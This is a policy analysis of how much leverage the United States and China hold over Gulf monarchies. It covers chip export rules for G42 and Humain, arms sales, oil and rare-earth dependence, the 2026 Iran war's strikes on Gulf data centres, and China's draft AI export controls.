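Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States can also require cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer information under a subpoena in a criminal investigation, even if they store it abroad. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the UAE and other countries saw this law and similar Chinese ones as eroding their sovereignty over data. G42 began building secure systems partly in response, and now presents such systems to American officials as proof that China cannot get in.

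The planned Abu Dhabi campus mixes these arrangements, because G42 would provide the site while American companies would run much of the computing. In September 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were still discussing whether to become tenants, with Google and Microsoft the furthest along, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Under the preliminary agreement of May 2025, American companies would receive 80% of the UAE's chips. If they do, corporate boards in California, Texas and Washington State will control most of the country's advanced computing.

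G42 was also looking for chips from AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, a company in which it holds a stake. Buying from them protects G42 if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but not if BIS restricts exports, because all three companies are American.

G42 has about four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. The machines in the United States are safe from Iranian drones and need no export licence, but American authorities could act against them directly in a serious dispute.

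The host government also has some power over American companies. Amazon cannot move a building out of Abu Dhabi, and the building needs Emirati electricity, water and permits. Employees there must also obey Emirati law. A government that controls the power supply can stop the chips from working, even if Amazon owns them.

### The F-35 dispute

Washington has tried to use arms sales in the same way, with less success. After the UAE normalised relations with Israel in 2020, the Trump administration agreed to sell it 50 F-35 stealth fighters as part of a $23 billion package. American officials feared that China could spy on the aircraft through Huawei equipment in the UAE's 5G network. The sale slowed under President Biden amid this concern, and the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *UAE suspending talks on F-35 jets amid US concerns over China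 ties*.

The Washington Institute reported at the time that Emirati officials instead blamed "technical requirements" and "sovereign operational restrictions". The second phrase suggests that they objected to limits on how they could use jets they had paid for. Both accounts may be true, since conditions meant to keep China away from an aircraft also restrict its owner.

The pressure did not achieve its aim. The UAE kept Huawei in its mobile networks. It also ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France in the same month it suspended the talks. Can Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, writes that the UAE has reportedly shown interest in China's J-20 stealth fighter as well.

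In November 2025 President Trump said he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, where the operators stc and Zain use Huawei 5G equipment. Saudi Arabia may have offered undisclosed safeguards, but an Emirati official could still reasonably conclude that using Huawei equipment had never completely ruled out an F-35 sale, and that the consequences of keeping it depend on who is president.

Kasapoglu argues for selling the F-35 to Saudi Arabia, calling it an effective asset that the Saudis could operate only with American help. The fighter needs American spare parts and software updates for decades, so its buyer becomes more dependent on the United States after delivery. An AI chip also needs some support, but it can run for years with little.

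### Reported Chinese military activity in the UAE

American suspicion of the UAE went beyond telecom equipment. Around 2020, US officials asked to enter part of Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi, and the Emiratis refused. US intelligence then collected more information and assessed that the base was hosting members of China's armed forces, according to two former senior officials quoted in Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. Both officials feared the Chinese could spy on US forces in the country. The main American base in the UAE, Al Dhafra, is about 20 miles south of Abu Dhabi.

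This evidence is thin. The two officials were anonymous and would not say how the agencies had reached their conclusion or what the Chinese personnel were doing. A refusal of access is consistent with their account, but governments have many reasons to keep foreigners out of a military base. The Emirati and Chinese embassies did not respond to the report, and it is unclear whether any Chinese personnel are still there.

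Anwar Gargash said the UAE had stopped the port project near Abu Dhabi because of Washington's concerns. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2021 that China was building a military facility at the site. According to *The Washington Post*, classified American documents leaked on Discord indicated that work had resumed about a year later. If the documents were right, American pressure delayed the project but did not end it.

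The Emirati and Chinese air forces openly trained together in Xinjiang in 2024, and Washington approved chips for G42 the following year. The US government evidently does not require the UAE to end military cooperation with China before buying American technology.

### Defence commitments to Qatar and Saudi Arabia

In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, although Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region. Three weeks later President Trump signed an executive order declaring that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security. The order promises "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary.

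Saudi Arabia signed a strategic defence agreement with the United States that November, during the same visit to Washington when it was designated a major non-NATO ally. The White House's summary mentions deterrence, easier access for American defence companies and Saudi payments towards US costs, but no promise to fight for the kingdom. The full text is not public.

Neither commitment went to the Senate as a treaty. A later president could revoke the Qatari order with a signature, and the current one could interpret it narrowly. Promises that are easy to withdraw give Washington more leverage than a treaty would, because the recipient has to keep earning them. They also give the recipient a reason to seek other protectors. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, eight days after the strike on Doha.

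### The 2026 war as a test of protection

The war with Iran showed how much the Gulf states depend on American weapons. The UAE said its air defences had engaged more than 2,200 Iranian drones and hundreds of missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post. In March the State Department approved possible arms sales of more than $8.4 billion to the UAE and about $8 billion to Kuwait, according to The Algemeiner's *US Approves Billions in Arms Sales to Middle East Countries*. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio bypassed normal congressional review to speed up almost $9 billion more in arms sales to Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026).

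Weapons can arrive long after Washington approves their sale. The Patriot interceptors that Gulf governments ordered would arrive too late for the war they were fighting. While interceptors are scarce, Washington can help friendly governments by moving them up the queue and punish others by making them wait, without refusing a sale.

American protection did not prevent attacks on American data centres in the Gulf. In early March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE, and another landed near a third site in Bahrain, damaging it, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service.

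The drones knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region at once, so the standard recovery plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Washington and Tehran had agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but Iran later fired another 15 missiles and four drones at the UAE, according to Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair*.

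Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because it supported American military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS for some of its computing, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of it. The outage also affected a Bahraini bank that used the same cloud and had no part in the war. Gulf governments therefore have to consider the risk of attack when hosting American companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the region might need their own missile defences.

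Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the strikes did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions, and that Iran wanted to create hesitation but failed. The July rule, which came four months after the attacks, supports his argument because it made it easier to supply the UAE.

The rule also shows that the war gave the UAE more leverage in Washington. BIS cites the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the fighting began, and the Emiratis pointed to India, which won better trade treatment after it became a major defence partner. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute rightly objected that help against Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". BIS also mentioned the UAE's export controls,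 but the timing suggests that the military help mattered more.

### Did pressure change G42 or move its business elsewhere?

G42 is the best test of American leverage because Washington made specific demands and outsiders can see some of the results. In December 2023, G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, including Huawei servers, according to Fortune. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, and G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. The conditions also required G42 to cut ties with Chinese engineers, according to CEPA, a US think tank.

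G42's hardware change appears to be real. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who praised the company's monitoring plans, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties to China. He was defending a policy he had helped carry out, but the CIA reportedly reached a similar view. Microsoft also had reason to look closely, because a breach could have cost it money and caused it trouble in Washington.

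After G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, press reports in 2024 identified Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company within Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, as the new manager of G42's China fund. The price and the exact list of assets are not public. If the reports are right, the investments moved from one of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies to another, and the UAE's exposure to Chinese technology hardly changed.

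KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the UAE in May 2025. Four months later, G42 itself helped build a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

How much this matters depends on what Washington wanted. Removing Huawei servers from the buildings that hold Nvidia chips reduces the risk of theft and spying, even if Lunate owns shares in Chinese companies. If the aim was to reduce Emirati support for Chinese technology, the pressure mostly just changed who holds the investments. It also came too late to stop the transfer of software that G42 allegedly made to Huawei in 2022.

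Timing helped the demand succeed. G42 wanted Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft, had received little of either, and had no comparable Chinese offer. Replacing servers cost it some money, but refusing could have ended its plans. The United States had none of these advantages in the F-35 talks. France had a good fighter for sale, and replacing Huawei would have disrupted phone networks nationwide.

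### How leverage changes after delivery

Lawfare argues that Washington should make continued access to chips conditional on further commitments, because Chinese companies cannot match American ones in quality or volume. The threat is strongest before the chips arrive. Suppose G42 received 100,000 identical chips every year, its share of the preliminary agreement, and none wore out. The second delivery would double its computing power. The sixth would add only:

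100,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20%

Better chips slow this decline. If each year's chips were 40% faster than the last, an invented figure, the sixth delivery would add:

1.4⁵ ÷ (1 + 1.4 + 1.4² + 1.4³ + 1.4⁴) = 5.38 ÷ 10.95 ≈ 49%

Losing that delivery would still hurt a company trying to train frontier models, because its rivals would have the faster chips. It would hurt much less if the company mainly ran chatbots and government services, which work well enough on older chips. The United States would therefore lose leverage sooner over Gulf governments that use AI more than they develop it.

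The US government would keep some power over the chips after they are installed. US export rules forbid anyone to deal with an item, including by servicing it, if they know it was involved in a violation. If G42 broke the rules, a repair company that knew about the breach could commit an offence by fixing the machines. Clusters of this size constantly need replacement parts and software fixes, so losing this support would gradually degrade them. The threat works only if the US government is ready to declare a violation, and so far it has preferred to negotiate.

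### What Gulf money and bases buy

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. According to BIS, it also committed under the July rule to match its AI data centres at home with investment in American ones. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the rule a significant relaxation and finds it unclear what the United States got in return. Matching investment benefits American builders and power companies, but it gives no assurance about who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi. Some members of Congress suspect that Sheikh Tahnoon's financial ties to the Trump family's crypto business, World Liberty Financial, affected the decision, but the White House denies that they did.

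The UAE has the most influence before it spends the money it has pledged. It can reduce a pledge if Washington disappoints it, whereas a finished data centre in Texas is within reach of American courts. The United States loses leverage when it delivers chips, because the buyer then has more freedom. An administration that wanted to keep its leverage would release chips in stages, as the investment arrived and audits found no problems. The rule does this loosely for G42 through the April deadline, but it sets no deadline for Emirati government agencies.

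US access to Gulf bases has no such schedule. Besides their main bases in Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE, US forces have used Emirati bases on the Red Sea to attack Islamic State fighters in Somalia, according to Middle East Eye. The United States could not easily replace these sites during a conflict with Iran. One of the former officials who described the Chinese presence at Zayed Military City doubted that the UAE would ever be loyal to Washington, but American commanders still needed Emirati runways three months after he was quoted.

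## What leverage does China hold over the Gulf monarchies?

China buys much of the Gulf's oil, makes most of the solar panels and batteries the region installs, and is Iran's main oil customer. There is no public record of Beijing using any of this to threaten a Gulf government over technology, even when G42 gave up its Chinese hardware. An oil boycott would hurt China about as much as the seller. Beijing's strongest tools are its export licences for rare earths and, if a draft from October 2026 takes effect, for some AI technology.

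### Oil dependence in both directions

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a country power over a partner when the partner would find the trade harder to replace than the country would. By that standard, China's power varies widely among the Gulf states. The shares below are rounded estimates from Chinese customs figures and the exporters' own totals, using 2023 data for crude oil and 2024 data for gas and total trade.

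| State | Share of its crude exports that China buys | Share of China's crude imports that it supplies | China's share of its total goods trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| UAE | 30% | 7% | 10% |
| Kuwait | 30% | 4% | 15% |
| Oman | 90% | 7% | 35% |
| Qatar | Mainly sells gas: about 25% of its liquefied gas | About 25% of China's liquefied gas | 20% |
| Bahrain | Exports little crude | Almost none | 5% |

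Oman depends on China far more than China depends on Oman. The gap is smaller for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both have large customers in India, Japan and South Korea. Together the four crude exporters supplied about a third of China's crude imports. That share would give them considerable power over China if they acted as a group, but they sell their oil separately.

Suppose Beijing ordered its refiners to stop buying Saudi crude, about 1.7 million barrels a day in 2023, and Saudi Arabia had to offer other buyers an invented discount of $3 a barrel to take it. The annual loss would be:

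1.7 million × $3 × 365 ≈ $1.9 billion

Oil is easy to redirect, so a Chinese boycott of Saudi crude would mostly change who ships to whom. If Saudi Arabia had to sell the 1.7 million barrels a day that China buys to others at a $3 discount, it would lose about 1% of its export revenue, assuming exports of 6.7 million barrels a day at $80 each. If its other customers demanded the same discount, the loss would rise to nearly 4%. Chinese refiners would have to outbid other buyers for replacement oil, and might well pay $3 more per barrel. The threat would be more serious during a glut, when other buyers did not need the extra oil.

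### What the 2026 war did to the oil trade

The war with Iran also tested China's dependence on Gulf oil by reducing its supply. In the first nine months of 2026, China bought 809 million barrels of crude from the Middle East and North Africa, about 509 million barrels (38.6%) less than a year earlier, according to *China Buys Far Less Middle Eastern Oil, as Exports Hold Steady* (Zhou, 2026). Saudi sales to China fell by 27.6% to 316 million barrels, and Brazil overtook Saudi Arabia as China's second-largest supplier after Russia. Kuwait's sales to China fell by 38% and Oman's by 42%.

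Brazil's extra oil, about 81 million barrels, replaced only a sixth of the missing supply. China made up for the rest mainly by drawing on its stockpile and refining less. It has therefore shown that it can do without a large part of its Gulf oil for months, which makes a boycott threat more believable than it was in 2025. But it would have to refill the stockpile before doing so again.

The fall was partly the buyers' choice. Saudi Arabia still had oil to sell because it had rerouted much of its crude to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea. MarineLink's *Saudi Crude Supply to China Remain at Record Low in July* (2026) reports that Sinopec, the giant state-owned refiner, bought no Saudi crude for two months in a row. Saudi Aramco had just cut its price to Asia by $6 a barrel, but the oil was still expensive and Chinese refineries were losing money, which is enough to explain Sinopec's decision.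 A political boycott might look the same, though. Beijing could tell Sinopec to stop buying and blame the market, and Riyadh would have trouble proving otherwise.

Chinese buyers came back quickly, taking 143.6 million barrels from the region in October, 43.8% more than in September, as Saudi shipments nearly tripled, according to *واردات الصين النفطية من الشرق الأوسط تقفز إلى الذروة في 2026* (لي (Vivian Li), 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026) puts China's total crude imports that month at an average of 9.88 million barrels a day, which is about 306 million barrels for the month. The region's share had therefore recovered from about 37% in September to 47%, close to the half that Zhou gives as normal. The true shares are a little higher because these official figures record almost no Iranian oil, which traders relabel.

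China's exports to the region fell only 1.4%, to $214 billion, while its imports fell 27%, to $115 billion. A surplus of nearly $100 billion in nine months makes the region a valuable market for Chinese manufacturers, which face high tariffs in the United States. Beijing would put those sales at risk if it started a trade dispute.

### Solar panels and batteries

AI data centres need a lot of electricity, and both Saudi Arabia and the UAE plan to get more of it from solar power. Chinese companies make over 80% of the world's solar panels and most of its large batteries. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, is building a plant that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. It chose the Chinese companies JinkoSolar, JA Solar and CATL as preferred suppliers. The plant is meant to deliver one gigawatt day and night, as much as the first stage of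 G42's planned campus would use, and its batteries could supply that much for 19 hours.

Saudi Arabia's dependence on China is growing. Acwa, a Saudi power and water developer partly owned by the Public Investment Fund, plans to increase its purchases of Chinese equipment by $15 billion a year, the head of its Chinese business, Saleh Al Khabti, told Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). The company also aims to invest up to $30 billion in China by 2030. Beijing could seize or obstruct those investments in a dispute, much as Washington could with G42's American data centres.

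An embargo on this equipment would work slowly. Solar panels last 25 years or more and keep generating without their maker's help, so an embargo could delay new power stations but would not shut down existing ones. Inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, are more exposed to interference because many have remote connections for maintenance. South Korean and American companies also sell batteries, but at higher prices and often with Chinese parts. An embargo would also hurt Chinese firms, which can make far more panels than they can sell.

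### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. China refines about 90% of them and makes an even larger share of the strongest permanent magnets. A data centre uses these magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and pumps. The optical amplifiers on long fibre cables contain erbium, and the gas turbines that may power the site have yttrium in the heat-resistant coating on their blades.

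In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and related magnets to any country. Within weeks some car factories ran short, and Ford closed one in Chicago for a week. In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider rules that added five more metals, covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and called for case-by-case review of materials for making advanced chips. These rules resembled America's own controls on foreign-made goods.

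China's export controls on magnets would be hard to target at Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. Gulf data centres buy finished servers, pumps and turbines. The companies that need the licences are parts makers in Japan, Taiwan, Europe and the United States, and most of their output goes outside the Gulf. To slow Humain's building programme, Beijing would have to withhold magnets from suppliers around the world or find out which ones were for Saudi Arabia. The October rules would have made it easier to identify those magnets, because they let officials ask about the final use.

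Rare earths have affected the Gulf more through Washington than directly. As part of a trade truce, China suspended its October 2025 rules until 10 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended for a year its rule on companies at least half-owned by organisations on the Entity List, which applies worldwide, including in Dubai. Beijing thereby loosened an American export control that applies in the Gulf without negotiating with any Gulf government. A future bargain could cover the rules on remote access or Chinese-owned buyers in the same way, and the Gulf states would have no part in the negotiations.

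Saudi Arabia is trying to depend less on China for rare earths. In November 2025, its state mining company, Maaden, agreed to develop a refinery in the kingdom with the American producer MP Materials and the US Department of Defense. Refineries take years to build, and turning rare earths into magnets is a separate industry.

### Weapons

China has sold the Gulf states weapons that the United States would not. Saudi Arabia secretly bought Chinese DF-3 ballistic missiles in the 1980s, when no Western government would supply missiles of that range. CNN reported in 2021 that American intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia was making its own ballistic missiles with Chinese help. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also bought Chinese armed drones, chiefly the Wing Loong and CH-4, after the United States refused to sell them Predators and Reapers. The UAE ordered 12 Chinese L-15 training jets in 2022.

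These sales are a small part of Saudi Arabia's arms imports. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States supplied 74% of the country's major arms imports in 2020–24. If China stopped sending drone parts, the Saudis could buy more Turkish drones, which they have already ordered. The missiles are harder to replace. Refusing to service them or to help with production would hurt Saudi Arabia, but China would lose sales of the one kind of weapon for which it has no serious competitor in Riyadh. China has no reason to threaten this while the missiles are aimed at Iran.

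### China's ties with Iran

Gulf governments would most like China to use its influence in Tehran. Before the war China bought around 90% of Iran's oil exports. It also hosted the talks that restored diplomatic relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran in March 2023, although Iraq and Oman had done much of the earlier mediation. In theory, Beijing could reward a cooperative Gulf state by restraining Iran and punish an uncooperative one by declining to do so.

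The war gave China strong reasons to restrain Iran, but China did little. *'The United States is undermining itself'* (Tang, 2026) reports that China refused when President Trump asked it to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil leaves. Iranian attacks struck projects in which China was involved. ISPSW (2026), a paper from a Berlin security institute, lists a port in Kuwait, Khalifa Port in the UAE with its Chinese industrial park, and work on another Chinese park at Duqm in Oman. It calls Beijing's appeals for restraint rather helpless.

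Robert Mogielnicki's *China’s Cautious but Steady Advance in the Gulf* (Arab Gulf States Institute, September 2026) finds that China chose not to use its position as Iran's main customer to contain the war. Mogielnicki does not expect it to impose strict terms on Tehran later either. In one reported exception that month, China pressed Iran to rein in the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, after Saudi Arabia appealed for help. A Gulf state might remember that favour, but it isn't known whether Iran complied.

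China's hold on Iran may also have weakened. China's imports of Iranian oil nearly halved after the war began (Gnana, 2026, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*), so it has fewer purchases to withhold. But Iran has so few other buyers that it may need the remaining sales even more.

Using Iran as a threat would be dangerous for China, because the attacks that would frighten Abu Dhabi would also interrupt China's oil supply, as they did in 2026. Xi Jinping has instead offered a diplomatic role. China Daily's *Xi urges new Mideast security steps* (2026) reports that in Cairo on 2 September he proposed that countries in the region build a new security architecture and said he opposed outside interference. The proposal includes no promise of protection, so it does not compete with American air defences.

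### What the agreements say

All 22 Arab countries have signed documents with China declaring support for the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme, according to Xinhua. China and Arab or Gulf states have also produced several texts that mention digital technology. None of the texts below creates an obligation that a court or an inspector could enforce.

| Text or meeting | Digital and AI content | What followed |
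|---|---|---|
| China–Arab League data security initiative, March 2021 | Principles against backdoors and against taking data from other countries without permission | No inspection system |
| China–GCC summit in Riyadh, December 2022 | Xi offers data and cloud centres, work on 5G and 6G, and ten digital economy projects within three to five years | Huawei opens its Riyadh cloud region in 2023 |
| China–GCC action plan, 2023–2027 | Technology is one of many fields for joint work | In force until 2027 |
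| China–Arab forum in Beijing, May 2024 | Xi names AI as a new field and proposes joint laboratories | Preparations for a second summit |
| ASEAN–GCC–China summit in Kuala Lumpur, May 2025 | Leaders agree to explore work on the digital economy, including AI | No binding instrument |
| Second China–Arab summit, due in Beijing in June 2026 | None | Postponed |

The 2021 initiative has the most detailed rules and is closely based on a global initiative that China proposed in 2020. Under it, technology companies should not build hidden access into their products or exploit customers' dependence on them. Governments should not make their companies bring home data collected abroad, and should use legal channels to request evidence held in another country.

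If China kept to these principles, they would address much of the American case against Huawei. But they are hard to reconcile with China's 2017 intelligence law, and the initiative does not specify which takes precedence. The rule on foreign data would also forbid what the American CLOUD Act allows, which probably explains some of its appeal to Arab governments worried about both powers. However, a Saudi official who suspected a Chinese company of breaking the rule would have no recourse beyond a complaint.

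Xi Jinping held three summits in Riyadh in December 2022, with Saudi Arabia, the six Gulf states and the wider Arab League. In his speech to the Gulf leaders, he proposed ten digital projects in areas such as e-commerce and communications networks. Huawei's cloud region arrived within a year, but it is hard to credit the diplomacy because many commercial investments that no summit had mentioned arrived in the same period. The diplomacy probably helped more by showing cautious Saudi officials that their own leaders approved of such deals.

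Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Calls for Peace Conference in the Middle East* reports that Xi told the 2024 forum in Beijing that China would now work with Arab countries on AI as well as oil, trade and infrastructure. He also promised to host the second China–Arab summit in 2026. *Wang Yi meets Arab League secretary-general* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, was still discussing preparations for the summit with the head of the Arab League in November 2025.

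On 17 May 2026 China's ambassador to Jordan, Guo Wei, announced that the summit had been postponed because of instability in the region, Zubeidi reported for Jordan Daily. The Jordan Times' *China-Arab Cooperation Forum postponed over regional circumstances* (2026) calls the event a forum and quotes him as saying that "current conditions are not yet mature". He denied any link with President Trump's visit to Beijing a few days earlier. No new date had become public by early December, so there is no summit text on AI to assess.

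Lower-level contacts continued. Political parties from all 22 Arab countries sent delegates to a meeting in Suzhou in November. A month earlier, an Emirati government delegation went to an industrial fair in Shanghai to look for technology and investment partners, as TradeArabia's *UAE eyes deeper industrial, technology links with China* (2026) reports. That was three months after Washington gave the UAE easier access to chips. The visit broke no known promise, because the United States has not asked the Emiratis to stay away from China in factories and machinery.

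### The unfinished trade agreement

A free trade agreement would be the first binding general deal between China and the six Gulf states. They opened negotiations in 2004 and have not finished them. On 25 October 2026 the GCC's secretary-general, Jasem Albudaiwi, met China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Doha, and both stressed the need to remove the remaining obstacles, according to Al-Madina's *البديوي يستعرض مع لي تشينغانغ آفاق علاقات التعاون بين مجلس التعاون والصين*. The Saudi newspaper describes the next step as a signing that would begin negotiations, although they are already under way. This may refer to a new round, or the wording may be a mistake.

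Reuters reported in May 2024 that Saudi Arabia was the main obstacle to a free trade agreement between China and the Gulf states, because it feared that cheap Chinese goods would undercut the industries it was trying to build. The Gulf states charge a 5% tariff on most imports, so abolishing it would save a buyer only $50 on $1,000 of equipment, but a new Saudi factory might need the protection. Saudi Arabia can evidently refuse an agreement that China has wanted for two decades and still trade with China on a huge scale. If China had strong leverage over Saudi Arabia, it would probably have obtained the agreement by now.

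### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through an open-source release or a published paper would be exempt, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing procedure. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

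The rules were still a draft in early December, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

Aramco's copy of DeepSeek and any Saudi company's copy of MiniMax's M3 should be safe, because anyone could already download those models. But the exemption for public technology may not cover humain-m3's new weights until Humain releases them. There is no evidence that the draft has delayed that release, but MiniMax may need a licence from Beijing to deliver any successor it makes for Humain.

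Huawei could face the same requirement if it sold one of its large AI systems to a Gulf customer, since the listed subjects include computing clusters. Because online access is exempt, a Saudi ministry could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but it would lose the privacy of hosting the model in Saudi Arabia.

The draft makes a Chinese supplier a less dependable fallback. In the earlier hedging example, the second supplier spared the government an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 7. That calculation assumed the supplier would be there when needed. If there is a chance *r* that Beijing blocks it at the same moment, the expected saving falls to:

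10 × (1 − *r*)

The hedge stops being worthwhile once *r* exceeds 0.3. A Gulf government can protect itself by downloading Chinese models while they are public, and the draft would give it a reason to prefer these public models to custom ones. It could also commission its next model from Mistral or train its own, as the Emirati developers of K2 Think did. If Beijing refused licences, Chinese developers would therefore lose customers in one of the markets where they have done best. Beijing's exemptions suggest that it knows this.

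### Attraction or threat?

Mogielnicki sees China's influence in the Gulf as mainly economic. He expects Gulf frustration over Iran to do little damage to business, and thinks the costs of a long conflict will make Gulf governments more open to Chinese trade and investment. El Kadi's findings on Chinese firms' low prices and readiness to adapt fit this view well. A Gulf government that buys from China on these terms is getting what it wants at a good price, from a seller that asks few questions about how it will use the product, and is not under pressure.

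The opposing view draws on "weaponised interdependence", a concept the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. They argued that a state gains power over others when it controls a point through which everyone's trade or data must pass, because it can then cut them off or watch them. China has such a point in rare-earth refining and something close to one in batteries. Its oil purchases are not such a point, because a seller can find another customer. Huawei's place in Gulf phone networks falls between these cases, because replacing its equipment would be slow and expensive.

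China has used trade as a punishment elsewhere. It restricted tourism and retail business with South Korea in 2017, put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020, and blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021. Australian barley growers found other buyers, including Saudi Arabia, which suggests that Gulf oil exporters might also find other buyers if China bought less from them.

China had good reason to punish the UAE at least twice, when the UAE halted work on the Chinese port facility and when G42 broke with its Chinese partners. There is no public sign that China responded to either with a boycott, a tariff or a withheld shipment. It may have complained in private. It may also have judged that retaliation would push the UAE closer to the United States, in which case it held back because its position was weak.

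Beijing mostly punishes challenges to its own security or sovereignty. It punished South Korea for hosting THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar could reach into China. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have bought the same system without any such reaction, presumably because their radars are aimed at Iran. Beijing also punished Lithuania for letting Taiwan open an office under its own name, which no Gulf state would do. In October 2022 Qatar and the UAE voted against holding a debate at the UN Human Rights Council about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people.

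On such matters Gulf governments already give China what it might otherwise press them for, and they lose little by doing so. Technology is different because Washington offers them something valuable for refusing Beijing. Chinese companies have won most of the contracts that the United States has not contested, on price and speed. When the United States has made a good offer, as it did with G42, China has had nothing comparable to withhold. China's leverage would grow if Gulf power grids came to rely on Chinese batteries and remotely maintained inverters as heavily as Gulf data centres rely on Nvidia, and Acwa's purchasing plans are a step in that direction.

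## Will Gulf alignment with US technology outlast today's leaders?

Gulf governments will probably still want American chips after President Trump and their own current rulers leave power, because no other supplier is comparable. The terms of their access are less secure. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and G42's licence-free access ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

### What a new leader could undo

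Export rules can change fastest. BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 in July 2026 and introduced a general limit on remote access four months later, both without a vote in Congress. Leber and colleagues think the UAE's new status may not outlast a change of leadership in Washington, because the UAE offered no visible concessions on China or Russia in return.

The durations below are estimates, except for the dates in the BIS rule.

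| Tie to US technology | Likely duration | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free chips for G42 and Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 | A new BIS rule |
| Licence-free chips for the UAE government and eight US companies | No end date | A new BIS rule |
| Sheikh Tahnoon's ties to Trump's circle | Most useful until January 2029 | A scandal, or Tahnoon's removal |
| Installed Nvidia chips | Five or six years in front-line use | Lack of parts and support |
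| Contracts for rented computing | Often two to five years | Sanctions or a dispute |
| Engineers and software | Several years | Emigration, or retraining on other chips |
| Gulf-owned data centres in the United States | Decades | A sale, or seizure by US authorities |

Data centre buildings in the Gulf also last for decades, but they do not tie their owners to the United States, because the owners could refit a hall full of Nvidia racks to hold Huawei ones.

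### How long the hardware lasts

Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of a server over six years in their accounts, and Meta over five and a half. In 2025, Amazon cut the period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. Chips can run for longer, but newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If each year's chips are 40% faster than the last, the hypothetical rate used earlier, a five-year-old chip does 1 ÷ 1.4⁵ ≈ 19% of the work of a new one.

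Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025, and G42 had its first batch by July 2026, according to Leber and colleagues. If these chips have a useful life of five or six years, they would leave front-line use between late 2030 and mid-2032, at least a year and a half after Trump leaves office.

Losing American support would not stop them quickly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia chips over 54 days, faulty processors or memory interrupted the work about 200 times:

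200 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 8% a year

Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, about two-thirds of the chips would still work after five years. A Gulf company could therefore keep using the chips it already had after falling out with Washington.

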